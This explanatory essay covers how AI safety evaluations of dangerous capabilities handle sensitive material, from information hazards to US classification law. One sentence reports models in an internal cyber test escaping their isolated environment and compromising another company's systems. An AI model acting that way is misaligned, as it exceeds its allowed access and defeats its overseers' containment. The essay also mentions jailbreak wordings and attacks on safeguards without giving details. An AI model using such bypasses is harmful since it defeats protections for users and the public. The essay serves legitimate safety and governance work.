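# AI safety work that needs secure or classified research settings

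## What makes some AI safety work sensitive

AI safety researchers try to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, and they publish most of what they find. A smaller part of their work deals with information they cannot safely, or in some cases lawfully, publish: how nuclear weapons work, how someone might produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical, how to break into computer networks, and how AI companies guard their most capable models. That work takes place in national laboratories, government agencies and AI companies, under rules that range from ordinary confidentiality agreements to formal classification, in which a government restricts information and punishes its disclosure.

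Much of the sensitivity comes from dangerous-capability tests, in which researchers check whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm.

### How a dangerous-capability test works

The simplest version is a written exam. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe how they built such exams at what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. To test whether a chatbot could coach a beginner through laboratory work with viruses, for example, a virologist writes a question the way that beginner might put it, perhaps about why a culture has failed, and avoids anything a quick internet search would answer. The virologist also writes a reference answer that spells out what makes a reply correct, partly correct or wrong. The model replies, usually in 100 to 400 words, and a grader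 compares the reply with the reference answer. Experts are too slow and expensive to mark everything, so a second language model does most of the marking and the experts check it. For a new system, the institute typically has people mark 50 replies in each exam and compares their marks with the second model's.

An AI model's score on a test of hundreds of questions means little until someone compares it with a human score. The choice of human matters a good deal, because an expert with plenty of time and web access performs at roughly the upper limit of human ability, while a hurried novice is closer to the ordinary user.

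The developer then has to decide whether to release the model. Developers commonly set risk thresholds, which are levels of measured risk that require some action. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, notes that such assessments determine whether systems costing billions of dollars reach the public. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) observes that the decision must be clear-cut even when the evidence is unclear. If the evaluation misses a dangerous ability, the company may release the model without the protection it needs.

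A model can fail to give an answer it is capable of producing, because the prompt suited it badly or because it was trained to refuse. Testers therefore put a lot of work into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to draw out a model's full ability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that poor elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

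Testers who want to find the limit of a model's capabilities often ask for a version that doesn't refuse requests. The better they elicit those capabilities, the more dangerous the replies they collect, and the greater the need for secrecy.

Besides the exam, researchers use red-teaming and uplift studies. Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it produce harmful output. An uplift study measures how much better a person does a harmful task with an AI model than with other available means, such as a search engine. The exam shows what a model knows, which is easier to measure but is weaker evidence of danger. This is because, as Carter Musheno notes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, a model may explain uranium enrichment to someone who has no centrifuges or uranium.

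### Where a secret can enter

The usual term for this problem, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Blueprints and pathogens' genetic sequences are obvious examples. Bostrom also includes attention hazards, where the facts are already public but drawing attention to them spares someone who wants to do damage a long search for the best way to do it.

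The exam questions can create that hazard, because even without its answer a question shows which steps experts think are decisive. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen published almost all of the instructions they give their automated grader, but blanked out the two worked examples.

Leaking the reference answers is usually worse than leaking the questions, because the answers are short and, unlike most dangerous advice on the internet, have been checked by an expert.

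The model's outputs are harder to manage, since nobody knows in advance what they will contain. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, describes a test in which the model writes detailed instructions for a real-world task and an expert judges whether they would be useful to a malicious actor. Any reply that earns full marks must be kept secure, because the expert has judged that it would be useful to such an actor.

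A model's measured capability can be sensitive too. Bostrom points out that demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it, and a would-be attacker could also use a high score to choose a model. This looks like the weakest of the six cases for secrecy. Several developers already state publicly that their tests no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, according to the *Singapore Consensus 2026*, and the public has an obvious interest in knowing this.

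A weakness in a safeguard may need to be kept secret only briefly, because an attack that exploits it stops being useful once the company fixes the flaw, as with an ordinary software bug. Safeguards include the model's trained refusals and the separate programs, called classifiers, that screen conversations for harmful content. One large competition produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial systems, according to the same survey.

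The last kind of sensitive information is the developer's trade secrets, which can be exposed because outside testers need access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that a tester who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. A tester who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

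### The sensitive part in each field

In nuclear work, the reference answers are the sensitive part. US law has a special category for nuclear weapons information called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines this as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it or removed it from the category. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes such information as "born secret" because it is classified without an official having to stamp it.

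In biology, the combination of test questions and reference answers is sensitive because much of the science is public and the experts add judgement about what goes wrong and what is worth trying. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which concentrates on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biological tasks for AI agents, follows the design rule that a test should measure such skills "while minimizing information hazards".

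Chemical tests have similar problems, but the outputs deserve the most attention because a complete and correct procedure for making a dangerous substance needs to be guarded. Making the substance to check whether the procedure works may be too hazardous, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges, so experts often have to judge the written procedure instead.

The sensitivity of cyber work also depends on its outputs, but here an output can itself be an attack. Breaking into a practice server with a planted flaw harms nobody, but someone with a working method of attacking software in real use needs no laboratory or rare material to do damage. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cyber test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

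Weight security means protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Researchers in this area study the defences rather than what the model knows, so the sensitive information is the weaknesses they find and the confidential details of how the company built those defences.

### Law, misuse and commercial interest

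A line in a test report may be redacted because the law requires it, because the authors fear misuse, or because a company wants to protect its business. The redaction looks the same in each case, so a useful question is who could remove it.

A researcher who holds classified information has a legal duty to protect it, which only the government can lift. The duty applies even if she thinks the information is harmless or finds something very similar in a library.

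Researchers who fear misuse of their work must still decide what to publish. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance recommends that developers publish their test methods and results in as much detail as they can without creating risks to public safety. This is sensible, but it leaves nearly everything to the developers' judgement. Bostrom warns that clumsily withholding information can also backfire, because an adversary who notices that something is missing may infer that it is valuable.

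Commercial interest protects the owner. A company can waive it, or share a secret under contract, whenever it sees an advantage in doing so.

These reasons overlap in practice. Model weights are the clearest example, because their theft would hurt the company and might also help a criminal. The overlap makes it easy to cite the more respectable reason in place of the real one. Charnock and colleagues group three things together as security risks: leaked design details, leaked ways around a classifier, and damage to a company's reputation if a model's worrying behaviour became public. Only the ways around a classifier would directly help an attacker, and avoiding embarrassment is a poor reason to withhold a safety finding.

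The distinction affects the quality of tests. Outside testers often cannot see a model's internals and have only days to work. Charnock and colleagues report that two groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Limited access makes testers more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies could manage most of the risk of wider access with tools from other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements. That seems right for trade secrets. It is less reassuring for a method of defeating safeguards, because the method would still work after a court awarded damages for a leak.

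Apart from these reasons, test questions may need to stay private because later models could train on any that circulate online and score well from memory. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore suggests keeping questions or answers private. A test with private questions, known as a held-out benchmark, need not contain anything dangerous, and the same advice would apply to a test of school algebra.

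### Work that normally needs no secrecy

Most interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model that produce its answers, can be public. An experiment can use harmless text and a model that anyone may download, so it has no dangerous answer key or replies. Most theory can also be public, such as mathematical work on how a system's goals might differ from its designers' intentions, because a theoretical argument may involve no model at all.

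Testing methods are often public for the same reason. The UK institute gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests. Researchers can also study hazardous knowledge openly by using a proxy, a harmless task that needs similar skills to the dangerous one. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a set of questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that researchers use to test ways of removing dangerous knowledge from models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists it among public tests, and has a separate category for private tests of skills relevant to harmful agents. Proxies provide weaker evidence, however, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that a lower score on one does not prove that the dangerous ability has gone.

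Some research is sensitive even though its field usually isn't. Access to a model's internal activity can make red-teaming more effective, so an interpretability result that shows how to switch off refusals is sensitive in the same way as a weakness in the model's safeguards. A study of an unreleased commercial model may also contain the owner's trade secrets, even if its topic is harmless.

### Why governments and companies need each other

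A company that wants to know whether its model could help build a weapon needs someone who knows how the weapon is built. According to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft, information about some threats "may be closely guarded" and developers may lack the expertise to assess them. Hiring a former weapons scientist only partly solves the problem, because the scientist is not allowed to share classified knowledge with colleagues who aren't authorized to receive it.

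In the United States, that knowledge is spread over many agencies. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, an announcement by the institute's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists the agencies that took part when the taskforce started in November 2024. They were the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency; the Department of Energy, including ten national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies took part.

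Government agencies can download and test open-weight models, whose weights are public, without asking anyone. For other models they depend on the developer for access, especially before a model's release, when a bad result can still change the decision to release it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, gets this access through voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which covers the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, reports that CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

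Organizations that work together on AI safety cannot always share all their information with each other. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, on a classifier for nuclear conversations. The agency had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations.

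## Deciding whether a project needs a controlled setting

Few sensitive projects are sensitive throughout, so it makes more sense to decide separately whether each part needs a controlled setting. For example, a virology exam for a chatbot may have a harmless purpose and an ordinary scoring method but include questions that should never go online. Restricting the whole project would hide a method other testers could use, but the questions would probably leak if the team handled everything as ordinary research.

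The team should assess whether the project needs a controlled setting before the work starts, because imposing secrecy late can backfire. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, point out that a public dispute over whether to publish something also draws attention to it, and bad actors can learn from the dispute which approaches experts fear. Some results are unexpected, so the team has to repeat the assessment once it has them.

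### The parts of a project

Six parts of a project are usually worth judging separately: the research question, the test items (questions and reference answers), access to the model, transcripts of its replies, the findings, and any resulting fixes.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) is the closest thing to published guidance. This brief from an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI models sorts the contents of a biological safety evaluation by how widely to share them. It recommends publishing the research question, the general design, the background of any human participants and the study's limitations, along with one sample question with hazardous details, such as the name of the virus, blacked out. It reserves a full threat model, which describes who might attack and how, for a trusted circle of government agencies,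 researchers and other developers. It restricts private test sets and specific weaknesses in a model to the few people who need them to make a decision.

Experts disagree about whether to publish elicitation techniques. According to a Frontier Model Forum brief, many wanted the techniques made public, but too few agreed, so the brief reserves the details for a trusted group and suggests publishing less specific information, such as the hours spent on elicitation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

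Outside evaluators can use full transcripts to verify a result or spot a bad method, as Charnock and colleagues note, but the transcripts might also contain hazardous advice. Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting whatever the result doesn't depend on. Restricting access to the model matters most when the developer has supplied a version that doesn't refuse requests, since anyone with a login could then produce new hazardous transcripts. It achieves nothing if the team is testing a model that anyone can download.

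### Kinds of hazardous information

Bostrom's typology helps a team see what kind of hazard each part carries. He classifies information hazards first by how the information travels:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a capable developer needs.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing to something potent that is already public.
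- A template hazard comes from an example that others imitate, such as a way of organizing a group.
- A signalling hazard comes from what a message reveals about its sender. Serious academics may avoid an important topic, for instance, because it also attracts cranks.
- An evocation hazard comes from the manner of telling, as when a vivid description provokes a reaction that dry prose would not.

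Bostrom also classifies information hazards by their effects. The most relevant here is the enemy hazard, in which an opponent grows stronger by obtaining information. His example is military research, where an enemy may use a country's own inventions against it. Testers who collect a model's most dangerous replies run a similar risk.

Redacting a sequence removes the data hazard, but a skilled reader still learns the idea if the surrounding text explains what the sequence was for.

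Bostrom catalogued information hazards but didn't estimate how common or serious they are. Lewis and colleagues applied his definition to biology and added ways to weigh cases against each other. Because the danger of a fact depends on who might use it and what those people already have, they reject the usual single scale from openness to secrecy.

### Five questions for each part

Whether a project needs a controlled setting depends partly on who could misuse its findings. Lewis and colleagues observe that only something like a state could build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in banking software. The number and skill of the likely attackers also matter. A few sophisticated attackers will probably find an easily discovered fact themselves, so hiding it mainly hurts defenders. If the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, hiding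 the same fact may stop most of them.

**What does it add to what is already public?** Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, apply this test to data for training biological AI models. They propose five levels, based on how much a type of data would probably add to a model's dangerous abilities, and would leave the vast majority of biological data unrestricted. As evidence that data matters, they cite the protein model ESM3, which performed noticeably worse on virus benchmarks because its developers had left viral proteins out of its training data. They acknowledge that the levels assume a model needs data closely related to the ability in question, and would need revision if models can generalize from less closely related data. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for checking which biological requests a model refuses, similarly separates a very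 narrow set of highest-risk topics, which researchers need extra vetting to get, from a broad set that a model should never refuse.

**Do scattered public facts become dangerous once someone combines them?** In the late 1970s, staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. Only four governments are thought to have had the secret until then, according to Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Lewis and colleagues compare such facts to pieces of a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing, and the most hazardous piece is the hardest to find, which may be a knack for some technique rather than an experimental result. Because experts choose the test items, a set can be dangerous even if every item comes from a published paper, so the team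 has to judge the set as a whole.

One consideration is who needs the findings for defence. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations published a paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone would alter smallpox in the same way. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues accept that warning people has value, but they set a higher bar for disclosure here because the worst outcome would threaten civilization.

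**Can anyone undo the release?** A team cannot reliably get a file back after publishing it, so when the hazard is unclear, there is reason to wait and possibly publish later. Waiting can also do lasting harm, most obviously during an epidemic, and Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. The right choice can also change with time. For example, a published genome becomes more dangerous as it gets cheaper to make organisms from scratch.

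### When several teams hold the same finding

A careful team can answer all five questions and still face a problem it cannot solve alone. Suppose ten teams independently discover the same hazardous finding, which would do more harm than good if it came out. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and publishes if it does. The chance that one team stays silent is 0.95, so the chance that all ten do is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. That leaves a 40% chance that at least one team publishes. In general, if N teams each have a probability p of making this mistake, the chance of a release is

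P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With twenty teams, the risk rises to 64%. To bring it back down to 5% for ten teams, each team would have to make the mistake only about once in 200 cases.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic team decides for everyone, even though nobody in the example is selfish or unusually careless.

The calculation assumes that the teams err independently. Teams that read the same guidance and consult the same experts tend to make the same mistakes, and if all ten always reached the same verdict, the risk would be 5% again. The true risk for a small field is probably between 5% and the calculated figure.

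The teams could talk to each other, but they may not know that the others exist, and describing the finding may itself spread the hazard. A team can instead require a stronger case for publishing when it thinks more teams could publish the same finding, or it can let someone else decide. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, sum up this second option as "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that a researcher may still believe that publication is safe while accepting the group's decision. They show that even a rule letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards release, but they suggest deferring to existing laws and institutions, such as the journals that agreed to screen papers for misuse and seek outside advice.

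Giving more people a veto is a poor safeguard. Suppose ten reviewers, judging independently, must all approve a harmless paper, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. There is then about a 40% chance that at least one of them blocks it. A majority vote among independent reviewers is much less likely to go wrong in either direction.

How much the curse matters in practice is disputed. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that people who act without wide consent have usually done good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. The arithmetic doesn't settle the dispute, because it assumes the finding is harmful. If most of the findings that worry researchers are harmless, someone who publishes alone will usually be right to do so. The curse is therefore a reason to consult others about the rare finding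 that could help cause mass casualties, but a weak reason for staying silent in general.

### The case for openness

Secrecy can harm the people it is meant to protect. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin. The journal agreed because existing antitoxins reportedly did not neutralize it. Lewis and colleagues recount that this also severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually obtained the bacteria, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Secrecy had delayed the discovery that the toxin was less of a threat than it first appeared.

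People also invoke secrecy to serve their own interests. Bostrom acknowledges that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that insiders gain status from access to secrets and so have a personal reason to defend secrecy. Kantrowitz thought a country would do better with openness in peacetime even if it cared only about military strength. Companies also have a profit motive. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients kept taking it.

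One argument against using a controlled setting is that attackers may already know what the project would reveal. This argument is strong when the likely attacker is a foreign weapons programme but weak when the concern is a large number of amateurs.

Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, since ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater. That seems the right default for most parts of most projects, so anyone who wants to restrict a part should have to justify doing so. The exception is the few parts that could help someone kill very large numbers of people. Publishing those is what should need justifying, because a mistake could not be undone.

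### An invented project

In a hypothetical project, a university group tests whether a chatbot can help a beginner rescue failed experiments with dangerous viruses. Virologists write 150 questions with reference answers. The developer lends the group a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and the group asks it each question 20 times, producing 3,000 replies. Someone also finds a wording that makes the public version answer requests it should refuse, and the group designs a filter to catch it.

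| Part | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research question and scoring method | Publish | Other testers need them, and they teach an attacker nothing about viruses |
| Questions and answers | Keep closed, except one redacted example | Together they show where beginners fail and how to recover |
| Access to the unrestricted model | Named staff only | Anyone with a login could produce new hazardous replies |
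| Transcripts | Keep closed, but let an independent examiner read them | The best replies are usable advice |
| Overall score, with a human comparison | Publish | The public needs it to judge the developer's decision to release the model |
| The way round the safeguard | Tell the developer now and publish after the fix | It helps attackers until the fix and other developers afterwards |
| The filter | Publish the general design, but hold back exact settings | Others can build their own, while attackers cannot rehearse against this one |

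The group can also split the questions. If 60 of them cover cell culture techniques that any biology student would learn, the group can check that those 60 reveal nothing about the rest, then publish them too.

Readers need a reason to trust a score from questions they cannot see. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a report state how many questions the test contained, how the graders worked, and which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability. The group that ran the test would show the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report. This is weaker than publication because readers must trust the independent body, but someone outside the group will have reviewed the details.

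The hardest decision is whether to publish the score. If it is very high and the safeguard is still broken, publishing it with the model's name shows attackers which model to use. The Frontier Model Forum advises against naming such a model if its weakness could significantly increase biological risk. More generally, its brief would let researchers keep most details private once a model crosses a danger threshold, and publish little beyond the overall level of risk. That is defensible as security, but it means the public gets the least information about the most dangerous models. In this project, the group could publish the level of risk immediately and add the model's name as soon as the developer has fixed the safeguard.

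The group should also write down why it closed each part. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a form with five entries: who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how large the harm would be, whether redaction or limited access would be enough, how far to disclose, and when to reconsider. A restriction would be invalid if any entry were missing. A committee with an outside expert would sign the form, a public log would record that the restriction exists, and anyone could appeal. The full procedure is only a proposal and would burden a small group, but setting a date for reconsideration takes almost no effort.

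### Signs of closing too much or too little

The same group could make the mistake of restricting everything because some of the questions are dangerous. Other testers would then have to reinvent the scoring method, and nobody could tell whether the score meant anything. Signs of over-restriction include a justification without a plausible attacker, a failure to check whether the material is already in a textbook, the lack of an end date, and a restriction that covers embarrassing results along with hazardous ones. Navaie warns that an exception for information hazards can become a cover for "selective opacity". A particularly bad sign is refusing a request from someone working on a treatment or a patch without considering a safer way to help.

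The opposite mistake would be to publish all 150 questions because each came from a published paper. The warning sign is that nobody has offered any argument except "it's already public." The reviewers may have looked at the questions one at a time and never as a set. Often only the authors have judged the hazard, and they have something to gain from publishing. Lewis and colleagues note that universities seldom grant tenure for papers that researchers decide not to publish.

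If the group discovers this mistake after publication, it has few good options. It can quietly take the file down and warn the developer, but a public retraction would prompt people to look for copies.

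## Choosing a level of control, from open publication to classification

The virology group in the last section decided to keep its questions closed, but it still has to decide how strictly to control access to them. It could send them to anyone with a good reason to ask, or keep them on two laptops in a locked room. If a government agency is paying for the work, the group may not get to choose. The table lists the usual options in the United States, from least to most restrictive.

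| Level | Who decides | Who may see it | What a breach costs | How it ends | Speed and hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Authors | Anyone | Nothing | It can't be undone | No delay, no limits |
| Publication with details left out | Authors, sometimes a journal | Anyone, apart from the details | Reputation | Authors release the rest | Slight delay |
| Held-out material shared on request | Authors or a custodian | People the custodian approves | Loss of access | Custodian opens or retires the material | Days or weeks per request |
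| Secrecy within a team or company | Managers | Chosen staff | Dismissal, perhaps a lawsuit | Managers change their minds | Staff can't show their work to future employers |
| Contractual confidentiality | The parties | Signatories | Damages or a court order | Expiry date or consent | Weeks of negotiation |
| Export-controlled technical data | Commerce or State Department | US citizens, permanent residents and licensed foreigners | Fines, up to 20 years in prison | Lawful publication or a rule change | Licences take time, and nationality limits hiring |
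| Controlled unclassified information | A federal agency, under a law or government-wide policy | People with a lawful government purpose | Discipline or loss of a contract | Agency lifts the control | Approved computers, usually no clearance |
| Confidential, Secret, Top Secret | An authorised official | Cleared people who need to know | Dismissal, loss of access, possibly prison | Usually a set date within 25 years | Clearances, approved premises, few foreigners |
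| Compartmented information | A few of the most senior officials | A short list of cleared people | As for other classified information | Officials close the programme or release the information | Smallest pool of staff |
| Restricted Data | Energy Department, under the Atomic Energy Act | Cleared people with nuclear access | Up to life in prison if the aim was to injure the United States | Only by a deliberate decision | As for other classified information, plus specialist review |

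Several of these levels can apply to the same file. A company's design notes might be a trade secret, fall under a contract with an outside tester and be subject to export control. The bigger division is between the levels up to contractual confidentiality, where the owners of the material can still decide to publish it, and those from export control onwards, where the government makes the rules.

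### Levels a team can set for itself

Leaving details out is the control that takes the least work, because authors do it once and have nothing to administer. Sharing on request takes more work than it seems to, because someone has to read the requests, decide who counts as a genuine researcher, and keep answering them for years. It is still a good choice for test questions, since another laboratory can check a score without the questions going online.

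Keeping work secret within a team puts much of the burden on its junior members, because a researcher who spends two years on work she can't show anyone has little to put in a job application. A contract binds outsiders, such as testers, to the same secrecy, but a court can do much more against a tester who signed it than against a stranger who finds the work on the internet.

### Controlled but not classified

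Export controls can apply to a conversation in a university office. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt, but a doctoral student on a visa is not, so her supervisor may need a licence before showing her the material. The State Department has a similar rule for military technical data.

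Most AI safety research involves no controlled technology, though model weights nearly became an exception. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control exports of the weights of the most capable closed models, but in May, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

Controlled unclassified information is a looser category, which a 2010 executive order created to replace the separate labels that dozens of agencies had been using. It covers material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy protects, such as details of weaknesses in federal computer systems. People don't normally need a clearance to see it, but a university that accepts it has to keep it on computers that meet federal security standards. A small laboratory may have to buy new computers and pay someone to run them.

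### Confidential, Secret and Top Secret

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for most classified information. As of August 2026, Energy Department regulations in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still named it as the governing order.

Under the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has authority to classify.
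- The government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced.
- The information belongs to a listed subject, such as weapons of mass destruction, the vulnerabilities of systems, or scientific matters relating to national security.
- The official can describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

The classification level depends on how much harm a disclosure could cause: "damage" for Confidential information, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. An official with significant doubt about whether to classify something must leave it unclassified, and one who doubts which level applies must choose the lower. For example, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes government nuclear specialists testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top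 Secret environment.

A reader of classified information needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know that particular information. Some programmes, which the order calls special access programs, also require the reader to be on a list of approved names. The power to create them belongs mainly to a few officials, including the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Unless a statute requires the program, the official must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal access rules would not protect it. Intelligence agencies have a parallel system called sensitive compartmented information. Under either system, a colleague with a Top Secret clearance may still not be allowed to read an AI safety project's results.

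The official who classifies something must also set a date or event for declassifying it. The default is ten years and the usual maximum is 25, though information that would reveal a human source or a key design concept of a weapon of mass destruction can stay classified for longer. Leaked information remains classified even if it is widely available online.

The second condition matters most to private researchers. If the virology group pays for its own work and has no tie to the government, no official can classify its questions under the order, however alarming they are. A federal grant doesn't automatically give the government control of the results, but a grantee or contractor who believes a result needs classifying must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency. The agency then has 30 days to decide.

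The United Kingdom classifies information as Official, Secret or Top Secret. Official covers most government business, including much that an American agency would call controlled unclassified information.

### The protection for basic research

The order forbids officials from classifying "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". This protects most work on how language models store facts or why they make mistakes. A team that studies how to extract weapons advice from a model would struggle to argue that its results qualify.

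University researchers rely more on an older document, National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). President Reagan issued it when officials worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American science. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary research and product development. The products of fundamental research are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the agency has to classify it rather than impose a lesser restriction, and should decide before awarding the grant whether classification is needed.

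The directive's last sentence makes an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early critique, called this a loophole, and export controls are an obvious example of what it might allow. COGR's *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001), a handout from an association of research universities, took the opposite view, presenting the directive as excluding universities' fundamental research from export controls altogether. Universities have mostly got what they wanted, because the export regulations separately exclude fundamental research that is intended for publication.

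The directive has lasted. In 2010 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a Defense Department memo that repeats that classification is "the only appropriate mechanism" for controlling such research. The National Academies' *Confucius Institutes at U.S. Institutions of Higher Education* (2023) treats the directive as policy that the government has reaffirmed. But because it is only a presidential directive, a president could withdraw it without asking Congress.

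A university can also lose the protection by signing the wrong contract. Suppose an AI company lends a laboratory an unreleased model and demands a veto over the resulting paper. If the laboratory agrees, it no longer intends to publish freely, so the work may stop counting as fundamental research, which would make any controlled technology in the project subject to the deemed export rule. A short review to remove the company's own trade secrets does not have this effect. The laboratory should therefore accept that kind of review but refuse the veto, for good scientific reasons as well as legal ones.

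### Restricted Data

Nuclear weapons information has its own system under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which the executive order does not change. Introducing an interview with the historian Alex Wellerstein, D'Agostino (2021) explains that the bomb was such a singular threat that keeping it secret seemed to need a special legal framework.

Under the Energy Department's regulations in the eCFR, new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed to be classified until the department's Director of Classification decides whether it is. The definition covers nuclear weapons and the production of the nuclear material that goes into them. The regulations apply to anyone who generates information that could be Restricted Data, even if they have never worked for the government.

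Under the rules in the eCFR, the Director must then weigh whether the information is so widely known that classifying it would damage the classification system's credibility, whether it would help a hostile state or a terrorist build a weapon, and whether publishing it would benefit public debate or the economy. Detailed weapon designs are presumed to be Restricted Data, while mathematics, basic physics and most civilian reactor technology are presumed to be unclassified. If significant doubt remains, the Director cannot classify the information.

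"Born secret" describes the presumption fairly but is slightly misleading about the outcome, and more so for private work. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information, according to the eCFR. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision, and the department must announce it in the Federal Register. Such decisions are rare. The most recent was in 2001 and concerned a laser process for enriching uranium, according to the Federation of American Scientists' review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy.

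Restricted Data has no expiry date, so it stays classified until an authorised person decides to release it. Anyone who wants to publish a document that might contain Restricted Data must first submit it to the department for review.

People with access to Restricted Data also must not confirm that a suspected secret is classified, or say whether it is accurate, even if it is already public, for example in a newspaper. An adversary could learn from either statement which of the many published accounts to believe. This rule is a problem for an AI company that has a transcript in which its model describes part of a weapon, because the only people who know whether the description is right are forbidden to tell an uncleared employee.

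### The *Progressive* case

The government has tested these powers against a publisher only once, over the *Progressive*'s 1979 article on the hydrogen bomb. According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, the article's author, the journalist Howard Morland, interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and used publicly available material. The government learned of the article before publication and sued to stop it. Its lawyers argued that the danger came from "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", and did not claim that Morland had stolen anything.

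Judge Robert Warren reluctantly granted a preliminary injunction against the *Progressive* because he thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine might contribute to a nuclear war. The magazine appealed. That September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by the computer programmer Charles Hansen that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine ran the article in its November issue.

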